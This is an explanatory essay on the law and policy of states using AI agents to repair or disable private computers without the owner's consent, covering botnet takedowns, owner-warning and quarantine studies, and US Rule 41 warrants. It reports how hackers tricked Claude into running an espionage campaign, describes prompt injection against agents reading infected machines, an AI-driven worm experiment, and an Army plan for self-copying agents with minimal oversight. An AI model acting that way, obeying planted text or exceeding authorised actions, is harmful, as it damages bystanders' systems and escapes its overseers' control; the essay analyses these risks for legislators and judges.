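# When the state may direct AI agents to act on private computers without the owner's consent

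## When a state acts on someone else's computer

In April 2026 the FBI announced that it had sent commands to internet routers in American homes and small offices, which Russian military intelligence had hijacked to steal passwords and email. According to the Justice Department, the commands collected evidence, restored the routers' proper settings and blocked the route the intruders had used. A court had authorised the operation, and the FBI was working with internet providers to tell the owners about it.

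American agencies do this kind of work under court warrants, and statutes in some other countries allow something similar. In the April operation, people wrote the commands and tested them before sending anything. An AI agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools) could take over some of that work, and might make repairs that no prepared command could. The question for legislators, judges and officials is when, if ever, a state may direct such an agent to act on a private computer without the owner's consent. Much of the answer depends on what the state does to the machine and whose machine it is, and both questions arise even without AI.

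### Malware, botnets and patches

Malware is software placed on a device to serve an attacker. It gets in through a weakness in the device's software or when somebody installs it by mistake. Attackers often tricked people into downloading Gootloader, the subject of the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The malware has infected at least 25,000 computers worldwide since 2018.

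Each infected computer joined a botnet, a set of infected devices that an attacker commands together. The people behind Gootloader used their botnet to infect more computers, then sold access to those computers to ransomware gangs, who typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. At least 44 American victims lost a total of about $28.8 million. Many devices in a botnet are useful to the attacker mainly for reaching other people, which is why a state may want to act on a computer whose owner has noticed nothing wrong.

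In the simplest botnets, every infected device contacts a command server, the machine from which the attacker sends orders, and often finds it by looking up a domain name. If authorities seize the domain name or the server, the infected devices keep requesting orders but receive none. In peer-to-peer botnets, the infected devices pass orders among themselves. Sality, a Russia-based botnet, ran for 23 years before authorities and security experts brought it down in 2026, and Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long survival to this structure. When there is no central server to seize, authorities are more tempted to act on the infected devices themselves.

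A patch is a correction that a software maker issues to close a weakness. It protects only the devices on which somebody installs it, and many people have never updated a router. Some routers are so old that the maker has stopped issuing patches for them. Closing the weakness does not remove malware already on the device, so an attacker who has broken in still has access. If officials delete the malware without closing the weakness, the attacker can return the next day. Remediation here means either patching or removing malware, though a thorough repair needs both.

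### A ladder of intrusiveness

States can do different things to a computer in the name of protecting it or protecting others from it. The table lists these actions roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Action | How it works | What it may cost the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning from outside | Officials send network requests to a device and note how it answers | Usually nothing, though a fragile device may falter |
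| Redirecting a botnet's traffic | Authorities take over the domain name or server that infected devices contact | Nothing on the device changes; the malware stays, and the authorities learn the device's network address |
| Ordering malware to delete itself | Authorities send the malware its own removal instruction, if it has one | The state has changed what is on the device; the original weakness may remain |
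| Changing settings | Officials alter the device's configuration, for example by blocking remote logins | The owner may lose a function they relied on |
| Installing a patch | Officials replace part of the device's software | The new version may clash with other software, or the installation may fail halfway |
| Copying data | Officials take files or activity records from the device | The device still works, but the state now holds information that may be private |
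| Disabling a machine | Officials shut it down, wipe it or cut it off from the network | The owner loses the machine, and so does everyone who depends on it |

Every action on the list except scanning and redirecting changes or reads something on a computer that the state does not own. Real operations tend to combine several of these actions. Against Gootloader, the authorities seized domain names and removed malware from more than 100 servers. The April router commands changed settings and copied evidence of the intruders' activity, though the Justice Department says they did not collect the content of legitimate users' communications.

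The order is only a rough guide to harm. Copying data is near the top because it invades privacy, even though it breaks nothing. Changing the settings on a hospital's firewall could do far more damage than disabling an unused server. The harm also depends on whether the owner can undo what the state did. Owners of the April routers could reverse the changes at any time by pressing the reset button or by logging in and restoring their own settings. Owners need a backup to recover files that an official has wiped, and they cannot regain the privacy they lose when an official copies their files.

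### Whose computer it is

The owners with the strongest claim to be left alone, or at least to be asked, are innocent victims, such as a household with a hijacked router or a small firm whose website an attacker has taken over. They may have neglected an update, but they have done nothing to anybody. They would presumably like the malware gone, but they would also like the device to keep working and may not want officials looking around inside it.

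A hosting company may discover that one of the customers renting space on its servers is an attacker. In that case nobody has broken into the server, because the attacker is paying to use it. The company is also much easier to deal with than ten thousand households, because it has an address and technical staff and can switch off one customer's account when it receives a request or a court order. If the state disables the whole server instead, it may cut off other customers who share the hardware but have nothing to do with the attack.

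The computer's owner may also be the attacker. In August 2026 American authorities seized domain names to cut off access to two platforms, QScan and QTRouter. According to the Justice Department (2026), Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used them against critical infrastructure in the United States. People who run hacking platforms have little ground to object when a state cuts off access to them.

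The victim's router and the hosting company's server are both third-party computers, meaning they belong to neither the state nor the attacker, even if an attacker is using them. Most of the hard problems concern these computers. One machine can also fall into several categories. The Gootloader servers, for example, included compromised sites running WordPress, a common program for publishing websites. On such a site, the business that publishes it is a victim, a hosting company may well own the hardware, and the attacker's code infects visitors. Officials may not be able to tell from outside whether an attacker rented the server that is sending out orders or hijacked it from, say, a dental practice. The person or agent in charge has to establish this before deciding what to do next.

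### What an agent adds to a fixed command

A fixed command is an instruction that people write and test in advance, then send unchanged to every target device. A judge can have an expert explain each line of it. Engineers can test it on the same models people have at home, as the government did in April with the affected routers' hardware and software. Once it works reliably on a given model, sending it to more routers of that model raises few new questions. However, a fixed command can deal only with situations its writers foresaw, so it suits large numbers of near-identical devices much better than a hundred servers set up by a hundred different people.

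An agent, by contrast, usually works in a loop, according to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026). A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes a plan and picks a tool, such as a program for running code. It uses the tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next, and can continue for dozens of actions without human input.

Suppose officials tell an agent to remove a certain piece of malware from a set of web servers and keep the websites running. On one server, it might delete a single file and stop. On the next, it might find that the malware has altered the customer database, and decide to restore last week's backup, change the administrator's password and restart the machine. Agents are useful because they can choose steps that nobody specified beforehand. This also creates a legal difficulty, because the official who authorises the work approves a goal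 and some limits but cannot review everything the agent will do. If the backup is missing three days of orders, the owner loses those orders without any official having decided that the loss was acceptable.

Testing is less useful for an agent than for a fixed command. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that regulators can assess an ordinary product once because it behaves the same way every time, whereas an agent's behaviour varies with its surroundings and changes as it gains new tools. A clean result on fifty test servers is still evidence of how an agent will behave on another server, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed command.

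An agent also reads what it finds, which exposes it to an attack that a fixed command mostly avoids. Language models receive information and instructions together as text, so an attacker can try prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a document in the hope that the model obeys it. Csernatoni and Pawlak discuss this mainly as a danger to office assistants that read email and web pages. The danger looks worse on an infected computer, where the attacker has already had the chance to leave any text they like.

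Like an agent, a human technician repairing a server would improvise, and a search warrant does not list every drawer an officer will open. But a technician works on one machine at a time and can be asked the next morning to explain a decision, while copies of an agent can make the same bad decision on thousands of machines before anyone has checked the first.

### Three degrees of delegation

"Using an AI agent" can mean very different amounts of handing over, and it helps to separate three.

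**The agent proposes and a person acts.** The agent examines the evidence, perhaps including data from the device, and drafts the commands. An official reads them and decides whether to send them. Legally this is close to the fixed command, except that the drafting is faster. The similarity depends on the official actually reading the drafts, which becomes doubtful if several hundred arrive an hour.

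**The agent acts within a list.** Officials decide beforehand which devices the agent may enter and what it may do there, and the agent carries out the work without asking again. The agent's freedom depends on how the list is worded. "Delete the file with this digital fingerprint" leaves it hardly more freedom than a fixed command would, while "remove the malware" could cover almost anything.

**The agent picks targets and methods.** Officials give the agent an aim, such as stopping a particular botnet, and it decides which computers to enter and what to do to them. The authorising official may not know whose property is affected until afterwards.

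The degree of delegation and the ladder of intrusiveness are separate scales, and an authorisation has to specify a level on each. An agent that chooses its own targets but only scans them from outside may trouble an owner less than one that recommends disabling a server, if the official reviewing its recommendations approves them all.

### What states are publicly known to do

As of early December 2026, no state has publicly acknowledged letting an agent repair or disable third-party computers on its own, whether it is limited to a list of targets or free to choose them. The government defensive systems identified in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) only detect threats and raise alerts, and an analyst decides each action. Secret use is possible, since governments keep secrets in this field.

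In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers had tricked its model Claude into running most of an espionage campaign, from reconnaissance to data theft. Csernatoni and Pawlak report the company's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human guidance. Anthropic attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. If that is right, at least one state has had an agent acting with considerable freedom on other people's computers. Because the purpose was to steal from the owners, the case is evidence of what agents can do but not a precedent for lawful repair.

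The American position is harder to determine. The Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses by itself, for offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. A June 2026 note in Small Wars Journal called this offensive use unconfirmed. Neither account establishes how much the model would do without a person approving each step, so we cannot tell which degree of delegation applies.

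More is public about the US Army, which uses agents on its own network, where there is no outside owner to ask. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in August that 17 teams, some made up of agents, search the Defense Department's network every day, and that humans remained responsible for all risk (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). By October, people were still checking the agents' work, and Eubank described how the command would reduce the guardrails step by step (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

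The same command wants to go much further on its adversaries' networks. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) revealed documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme that would build agents to move through enemy systems and "neutralize" targets. It is at an early stage, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), the Army would set some initial triggers for what and where to attack, but the software must work with minimal human oversight. In one hypothetical from a presentation to vendors, an agent on a laptop finds other devices on the same network and makes a copy of itself tailored to each.

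That would come close to letting an agent pick its own targets, and it could easily affect third parties. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked The Intercept what route such an agent would take, and whether it might bring down an American water utility because the enemy had set up its command server there. Attackers like to work from other people's machines, so even a weapon aimed only at an enemy may have to pass through a bystander's computer.

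Money and official interest are both growing. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that US Cyber Command, which runs the military's digital operations, requested $5 million for AI in cyber operations for fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in May that he expected automatic patching by agents to spread across industry and government. In Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*, he named rural hospitals and wastewater plants among the private systems that need patching before adversaries reach them. Michael was talking about the ability to patch these systems, which is separate from permission to do so. If a hospital would gladly accept the help, the state has no reason to enter without asking.

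## Deciding whether entry without consent is needed

An official should have to show that less intrusive measures would not work before entering a private computer without the owner's consent. Edgar (2024) proposes in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* that Congress adopt such a test by authorising the remote deletion of malware only where voluntary approaches have proved ineffective.

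It is hard to prove that warning owners works, because some infections end without any official action. Owners restart a router, replace it or install an update for unrelated reasons. If half the infected devices are clean a month after a warning, the warning may have caused much of that or none of it. Officials can measure its effect only by comparing those owners with others who received no warning.

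### Warning the owner

Email is the cheapest way to warn people, but its results vary widely. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews large campaigns by security researchers. In 2014, researchers wrote to the operators of 212,805 machines exposed to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and 57 percent of the problems went away. In a 2016 campaign about industrial control systems and other exposed equipment, the highest rate was 18 percent. Heartbleed had received wide news coverage, which a government can't arrange for every flaw.

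*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (Vallet and Monnier, 2026) describes a more recent test, which found no clear benefit from privately reporting problems to organisations. In March 2026, the researchers examined the public-facing systems of 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations, and sent private reports covering 43 of their domains. By November, 52 percent of the serious problems had disappeared from the domains covered by a report, compared with 54 percent from the others. The groups were small and not random, so the reports may have had a modest benefit that the test missed. Eight months after receiving a report, some organisations still had databases open to the internet.

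Owners who receive a warning may not believe it. Takashima (2026), in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*, describes a study of how people in Japan react to official warnings about their home devices. The warning email caught the attention of only 5 percent of participants, and 83 percent found it suspicious or took it for spam when they read it. Takashima does not give the number of participants. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a criminal might send a similar email. Internet providers also told Takashima's institute that businesses respond quickly, that households are hard to reach, and that people cannot act on a warning that doesn't identify the device at fault.

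Researchers in Japan have also offered people a free service that scans their devices. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports that 114,747 people used it between February 2022 and May 2024. The service notified 417 of them that they had a vulnerable device and 171 that they had an infected one. Perhaps mostly careful owners come forward, or perhaps infected homes are rare. Either way, a service like this finds few of the devices a state would want to repair.

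### Going through internet providers

Internet providers can tell which customer was using an address at a given moment, which officials usually cannot do. The best-known attempt to use this knowledge is the 2011 operation against Coreflood, a botnet used for bank and wire fraud. The FBI took over its command servers and gave providers the addresses of infected customers. Edgar writes that the providers' warnings to subscribers cut the number of infected American machines from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, and that the machines still infected showed the limits of voluntary efforts.

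In the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), U.S. prosecutors explained that they were counting daily requests from infected computers to a substitute server run by the FBI. A computer that restarted several times a day sent several requests and one that stayed off sent none, so nobody knew how many computers were infected.

The fall also had causes other than the warnings. Under a court order, the FBI was using its server to send stop commands to the malware on American computers. Coreflood could also no longer update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up with it. Requests fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States within ten days, but they also fell by more than 75 percent abroad, where the FBI sent no stop commands and its warnings had probably reached fewer victims. It is therefore hard to attribute most of the American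 decline to the warnings. In June, when the decline had levelled off, an FBI agent nevertheless told the court that notification was probably responsible for it "in large part", as Krebs on Security (2011) reported.

Coreflood is better evidence that asking owners for consent can work. The FBI obtained written consent from 24 victims and sent about 19,000 removal commands to their computers, and none of those victims reported harm. One owner can consent for hundreds of computers at once. The victims the FBI could identify included banks, universities and hospitals, and one hospital network had around 2,000 infected computers.

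Hosting companies are a less dependable channel. According to *Behind the Curtain* (2025), many do not watch closely for continuing abuse or make customers fix it, sometimes because they have so many customers.

Japan has made warnings through providers a permanent programme, NOTICE. Since February 2019 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research body, has looked for connected devices such as routers and cameras that ask for a password, and has tried common passwords on them. A special statute permits this. According to Eto and Kasama (2025), *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years*, NICT tries about 600 pairs of usernames and passwords. If one works, it sends the address and the time of the connection to the provider, which warns the customer. By December 2023 the programme covered about 112 million addresses, and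 NICT sent providers 61,845 reports in that fiscal year.

For the two login systems that NICT has tested from the start, the monthly number of devices with guessable passwords fell 32 percent, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 three years later. Eto and Kasama point out that new devices keep appearing, so owners probably fixed more than the net figure suggests. But there was no comparison group, and some of the drop may have come from people throwing out old cameras anyway. Eto (2025), in *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況*, reports that such declines tend to level off, with some devices remaining vulnerable. In April 2025, after extending the tests to web logins, NICT found 14,667 devices with guessable passwords.

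NOTICE also shows that warning owners can be intrusive. To find out whom to warn, the state logs in to people's cameras and routers without their consent. It logs in only to test the password, but a legislator who approves such a programme as an alternative to entry is still approving some entry.

### Cutting infected customers off

Besides writing to a customer, internet providers can quarantine the connection, replacing almost every web page with a notice about the problem. At one European provider, quarantined customers could still reach 41 approved sites, including banks, webmail and clean-up tools. They could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but lost that option after two quarantines within a month.

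Two studies measured the results at a European internet provider. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 123 customers to quarantine, an email or no warning for 14 days. All had devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over routers, cameras and similar equipment. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,688 customers with vulnerable devices, which attackers could use to flood other people's networks with traffic. The provider's weekly routine and limited capacity determined, more or less at random, which treatment each customer got.

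| Devices | Quarantine | Email only | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected with Mirai: share clean after 14 days | 92% | 77% | 74% |
| Vulnerable to misuse: share no longer detected in a later month | 87% | 76% | Over half |

Email made no detectable difference for infected devices, but quarantine did, and it also cut the median length of infection from 66 hours to 26. Mirai disappears when a device restarts, which probably explains much of the recovery among customers who received no warning. All these recovery rates may therefore be too high for malware that survives a restart. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only five had another infection in the following five months.

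Customers do not have to follow the instructions perfectly. In a later trial, only 24 percent of the customers warned completed all five recommended steps, but 92 percent completed at least one (Turcios Rodriguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021, *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*).

Quarantine leaves the device alone but disrupts the household. A family might well rather have officials delete a file than lose its connection for a day, and about 11 percent of the customers warned about vulnerable devices complained about the disruption. Capacity is also limited, since the provider in that study could quarantine only 100 of its roughly two million retail customers at a time. Providers have little reason to pay for more capacity, because most victims of the attacks are other providers' customers. A government could pay for it, and should find out the cost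 before declaring entry necessary.

### Fixes by vendors and providers

Sometimes a company already has the authority to fix a device, or can protect it without accessing it. In March 2022, NICT's passwords worked on a large number of devices at one Japanese provider, more than 4,000 of them apparently the same model. They were routers that the provider had issued and managed, and it had installed corrected software on them by early May. In another case that Eto describes, a Japanese manufacturer distributed an update for its wireless router while NOTICE warned the owners. The number of infected routers trying to spread malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000.

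In May 2024, NICT counted 13,939 vulnerable routers of a type built into the walls of Japanese apartments. A provider serving the buildings then blocked access to the routers' settings page from the internet, and in June the count was 1,295. Nobody entered a router, and no tenant had to do anything. There was no comparison group, but the count fell so suddenly, just when the provider acted, that there is little doubt about the cause.

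Such fixes need a company that is still responsible for the device, and many old devices have none. For example, the routers that Chinese state hackers used in the KV botnet were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The Justice Department announced in January 2024 that the FBI had disrupted the botnet. Stricter rules for new products will not help with these old devices. Eto found that between 83 and 96 percent of the devices with guessable passwords were models that had gone on sale by 2019, before Japan's security standards for new equipment took effect.

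A state can also set a legal deadline for patching. In May 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Officials Consider Three-Day Patch Rule in Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos*, American officials were considering whether to give federal agencies three days, instead of two weeks, to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Security specialists said that most organisations could not test and install patches that quickly without risking disruption, and that agencies could not patch some old systems at all. European law imposes a more general duty on ports and shipping companies to manage their cyber risks, but Vallet and Monnier found at least one possible sign of non-compliance at 89 percent of the organisations they examined. A patching deadline for households would be even harder to enforce.

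### The case that these measures are now too slow

AI has shortened the time available to fix software flaws. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it wrote that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting these flaws. Fixing a flaw takes more steps than finding it. A vendor has to write a patch, and then an organisation has to find the affected machines, test the patch, schedule downtime and sometimes satisfy a regulator. If discovery speeds up and these steps do not, the number of known but unfixed flaws will grow.

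AI-driven worms make the delay more dangerous. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released a worm controlled by an AI agent on an isolated network of 33 machines. Across 15 runs, it spread to an average of 62 percent of the machines in seven days. Earlier worms exploited a fixed set of weaknesses, so owners could stop them by patching those. This one chose a different attack for each machine, and it used three flaws that became public only after its language model's training had ended. The experiment shows that the method works, but the 62 percent is not a forecast for a real network, because the researchers had planted a known weakness on every machine.

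The potential losses are large. Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed security experts and forecasters for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to exploit the most dangerous kind of flaw. Each round of the survey had only about 20 respondents, and most of the work was done before Mythos.

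The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* that hundreds of millions of devices will run vulnerable software more or less for ever, and that the only practical defence in the short term is to "inoculate" them. AI models would find a way into each old device and use it to protect the device before an attacker arrived. Computers would monitor their neighbours on the network and act within seconds of receiving a report of a new weakness. Madhavapeddy thinks models could do this without the original source code, even for a router or a pacemaker.

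He does not say who would run the system or answer for its mistakes. A follow-up to his post shows why this matters. The maintainer of a popular program wanted to repair old copies on millions of devices and had the means, but a lawyer advised that doing so would be illegal.

### Worms that repair

The debate over benevolent worms long predates AI agents. In eWeek's *Good Worms Not Mature* (2003), Martha Stansell-Gamm, then head of the US Justice Department's computer crime section, answered a columnist who wanted worms to patch security holes across the internet. She noted that technical experts were the loudest opponents, and asked who would be liable if the code behaved differently after release than in the laboratory.

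She also rejected the argument that careless owners have in effect given permission, because treating neglect as consent would let anyone in, including people with bad intentions. She suggested that providers could obtain permission through their terms of service, or that a government could authorise repairs under objective standards, as it does when it quarantines people during an epidemic. She acknowledged that the quarantine comparison is imperfect because health officers mostly enforce their rules locally, while a worm spreads beyond the local area.

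Three months later, somebody tried it with the Welchia worm, which entered Windows computers through a weakness that the Blaster worm was also using. Welchia deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But it also searched for more computers so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks, including some that Blaster had not affected much. Its author had no authority over any of the machines and no way to recall the worm.

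Inoculation does not have to spread by itself. Officials could send repairs from their own servers to a fixed list of devices, which would avoid most of what went wrong with Welchia. But they would lose much of the speed that makes Madhavapeddy's proposal attractive, because somebody would have to compile and check the list.

### Infected or merely vulnerable

Some arguments for entry concern only devices that already contain malware. Others would justify entry into any device with a known weakness, which is a far larger power. In April 2025 NICT saw at most 1,011 Mirai-infected addresses in a day. That month it also found 14,667 devices with guessable passwords and another 4,119 with serious flaws in their built-in software. The infected and vulnerable groups may hardly overlap. According to *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明*, the devices that NOTICE finds are probably not yet infected with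 Mirai, because Mirai shuts the remote login after taking a device over.

Preventing harm to other people is the best reason to enter a device without consent. This reason is much stronger for infected devices, which may already be attacking someone, than for vulnerable ones, which might never do so. Infection is also easier to confirm, because an infected device contacts the attacker's server or attacks other devices, while vulnerability is often guessed from the model and software version. NICT checks for flaws in built-in software this way, without testing the device. A state that patched devices on that basis would enter some that were already safe.

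Owners' likely wishes also matter. Officials who delete malware can reasonably assume that the owner would agree, since almost nobody wants it, but they cannot assume this when they fix a weakness. In the study of vulnerable devices, Çetin and colleagues found that 16 percent of the customers warned were unwilling to fix the problem because they did not want to change how they used the device. A setting that an official considers negligent may let the owner check on a parent's house from abroad.

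The lack of vendor support is a reason to act, but it also makes acting more dangerous. On an infected device, officials can often remove the malware and block the way it got in, but for a device that is only vulnerable, they might have to write a patch that the manufacturer never tested. A faulty patch could disable the device, and with a pacemaker, that risk alone should rule out entry without consent.

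The one argument for entering devices that are vulnerable but not yet infected is speed, because removing a fast worm after it arrives may be too late. But repairing one weakness would not stop a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, which can look for another. The argument is stronger when an attack is already spreading through one known weakness. Even then, a provider may be able to block the route for everyone, as the provider in the Japanese apartments did.

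On this evidence, entry to remove malware can pass the necessity test if the infection is harming others and quarantine or a provider's block is unavailable or has failed. Such entry can include fixing the weakness that let the malware in. Entry into devices that are vulnerable but not infected needs a separate, much narrower justification. An attack must already be under way, there must be no way to block it from outside the device, and the owner must be able to reverse the change easily. Madhavapeddy's standing programme of inoculation would not meet those conditions.

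## Finding the legal basis: American warrants

Even after showing that entry is necessary, officials need a law that permits it. When Edgar wrote in 2024, Congress had passed no statute specifically allowing the government to delete malware from private devices. The FBI still has to ask the courts for search warrants, the same kind of order that lets police search a suspect's house. Most of the legal difficulty comes from using search warrants to repair devices.

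### What a search warrant requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause and a sworn statement, and the warrant must state exactly where officials will search and what they will seize. Lawyers call this last requirement particularity. The framers wanted to prevent general warrants, which had let colonial officials search almost anywhere they liked.

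Probable cause is a modest standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), officials need more than a reasonable suspicion but do not have to show that they are more likely right than wrong. They must show a likelihood that the items they seek are connected with a crime and are in the place they want to search. They may seize evidence, illegal goods, or an "instrumentality", meaning property used to commit the crime. A hijacked router can be an instrumentality even if its owner has done nothing wrong.

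Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs how officials apply for a warrant. They usually go to a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles warrants, and the judge hears only the government's side. If there is probable cause, the judge "must issue the warrant". Rule 41 does not require officials to show that warnings or quarantine have failed. Congress did write a necessity test into federal wiretap law, which requires officials to exhaust other investigative methods first.

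### Playpen and the wrong judge

Before December 2016, a magistrate judge could generally authorise searches only within their own district, one of 94 in the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* lists four exceptions: property that might leave the district before the search, terrorism investigations, tracking devices installed inside the district, and property in US territories or diplomatic missions. None helped when officials did not know where a computer was.

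In 2013 the government asked Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Texas, for permission to search an unknown computer in an unknown place that it suspected had been used in a fraud. Smith refused. None of the rule's exceptions applied, and the government had not explained how it would find the right computer, so it might search an innocent person's. That September the Justice Department asked the federal judiciary to change the rule.

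The change became more urgent because of Playpen, a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse. Its visitors used Tor, software that hides a user's internet address. After a tip from a foreign intelligence agency in 2014, the FBI seized the site's server in North Carolina and kept the site running from government servers in Virginia. A single warrant from a Virginia magistrate judge let the FBI infect the computer of anyone who logged in, more than a thousand in all, with software that revealed the computer's location. Agents then obtained individual warrants to search the visitors' computers.

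Defendants across the country argued that a judge in Virginia had no power to authorise searches elsewhere. By September 2016, The Intercept reported, three courts had ruled for defendants and 11 had upheld the warrant. Most judges who found the warrant unlawful still admitted the evidence because the FBI agents had acted in good faith, but some excluded it. The rulings against the FBI were about which judge had signed the warrant, and did not settle whether one warrant should be able to cover a thousand unidentified computers.

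Edgar traces the amendment to this investigation, but the Justice Department had asked for it before the Playpen tip arrived. The amendment more likely originated with the Texas refusal. Playpen then showed how many prosecutions the old rule could endanger.

### What the 2016 amendment allows

A committee of judges and lawyers drafted the amendment, the Supreme Court adopted it, and it took effect on December 1, 2016. It did not need a vote in Congress, which could have stopped it only by passing a law. Bills by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe to do so failed. Several advocacy groups had argued that a power this large should come from legislation.

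One half of the amendment covers computers whose location somebody has hidden, as in Playpen. The other half, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), is for botnets. Under it, a magistrate judge in any district where part of the crime may have happened can authorise officials "to use remote access to search electronic storage media" and to seize or copy the information there, inside or outside the district. The computers must be "damaged without authorization" and "located in five or more districts", and officials must be investigating a particular kind of hacking.

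That kind of hacking is an offence under 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), part of the main federal computer crime law. The offences in that provision include deliberately damaging a "protected computer" by sending it code or commands. A protected computer is one used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, so almost anything connected to the internet qualifies.

The law defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. In their warrant applications, FBI agents treat the presence of malware as damage in itself, even if the device still works well for its owner. But a router that nobody has broken into is not damaged, even if its password is easy to guess. It also contains no evidence of a crime, so an ordinary warrant would not cover it either. American officials would therefore need a new statute to repair devices that are vulnerable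 but not infected.

The five-district condition spares prosecutors from applying to as many as 94 courts at once. If the infected computers are all in one or two districts, officials can use the older rules. The condition is easy to meet when a botnet has hundreds of devices, and the FBI may rely on where the devices appear to be. According to Techdirt's *FBI Flexes Rule 41 Powers*, the FBI told a judge in 2021 that a group of email servers was "presumptively U.S.-based" and appeared to be in at least five districts.

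The amendment determines only which court may hear a warrant application. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), which drafted it, wrote in its notes that the constitutional requirements "must still be met". The committee left judges to decide, case by case, how specifically a warrant for remote searches must describe its targets.

### One application, step by step

In December 2023 an FBI agent in Houston swore by telephone to the facts in the *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*. The FBI was targeting the KV botnet, a network of old Cisco and Netgear routers that Chinese state hackers used.

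The agent first described how the hackers had put malware on home and small-office routers without permission. They sent their traffic through these routers to look like local internet users while breaking into other American networks. Restarting a router removed the malware, but owners had no reason to restart a device that seemed fine, and the hackers could infect it again.

The FBI knew the addresses of some infected routers in southern Texas but did not have a complete list. To find the others, it proposed to send out one of the botnet's own commands, which an uninfected router would not receive or answer. An infected router would reply with its internet address, the ports it used to communicate and the addresses of the machines that controlled it. The FBI would then act only on infected Cisco and Netgear routers in the United States.

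The agent asked to "seize" these routers while leaving them with their owners. The FBI would delete the malware, prevent reinfection, block contact with the rest of the botnet and stop an encrypted channel that the hackers used. It could also restrict any surviving malware to communicating with itself. The agent argued that these steps interfered with the owners' control enough to count as a seizure. A judge could authorise this because the hackers had used the routers as instrumentalities of crime. The agent also argued that the owners' innocence made no legal difference, because the Supreme Court had held in 1978 that a warrant can cover the property of people who are not suspects.

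The warrant's wording is awkward because it lets the FBI "seize the Target Devices" but also states that it does not authorise the seizure of any tangible property, which includes routers. The FBI presumably meant that it would take control of the router's data and settings without removing the router itself. The rule was written for police who collect evidence, so the FBI agent had to describe a repair in those terms.

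The agent also promised that the FBI would not collect the content of anyone's communications, install software or touch any other malware. The agent said the FBI had tested the deletion command on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had found in the botnet without affecting legitimate files, and that owners could reverse the changes. The FBI could repeat its commands at any hour for 14 days and wait up to 60 days before telling the owners. Prosecutors obtained four nearly identical warrants.

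A judge reading this application could check whether it described a crime and a way of finding the infected routers, but had no obvious way to check the testing, which the FBI had done itself.

### Nine operations

The FBI has used court orders to clean up computers and routers in at least nine operations since 2021.

| Operation | Devices | What the FBI did | Court approval | What the owner can undo |
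|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, April 2021 | Email servers holding hundreds of web shells (scripts that give an attacker remote control) | Copied and deleted the web shells | Warrant | Nothing; the malware is gone |
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Hijacked firewall devices that sent orders to the botnet | Copied and deleted malware, blocked remote access | Warrant | Probably the block on remote access |
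| Snake, May 2023 | Eight computers | Stopped the malware and overwrote its vital parts | One warrant | Nothing; the malware no longer works |
| KV, from December 2023 | Hundreds of routers | Deleted malware, blocked reinfection and contact with the botnet | Four warrants | The blocks |
| Moobot, January 2024 | Hundreds of routers | Copied and deleted stolen data and malicious files, blocked remote management, recorded routing data | Court authorisation | The block on remote management |
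| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Ordered the malware to delete itself | Nine warrants | Nothing; the malware is gone |
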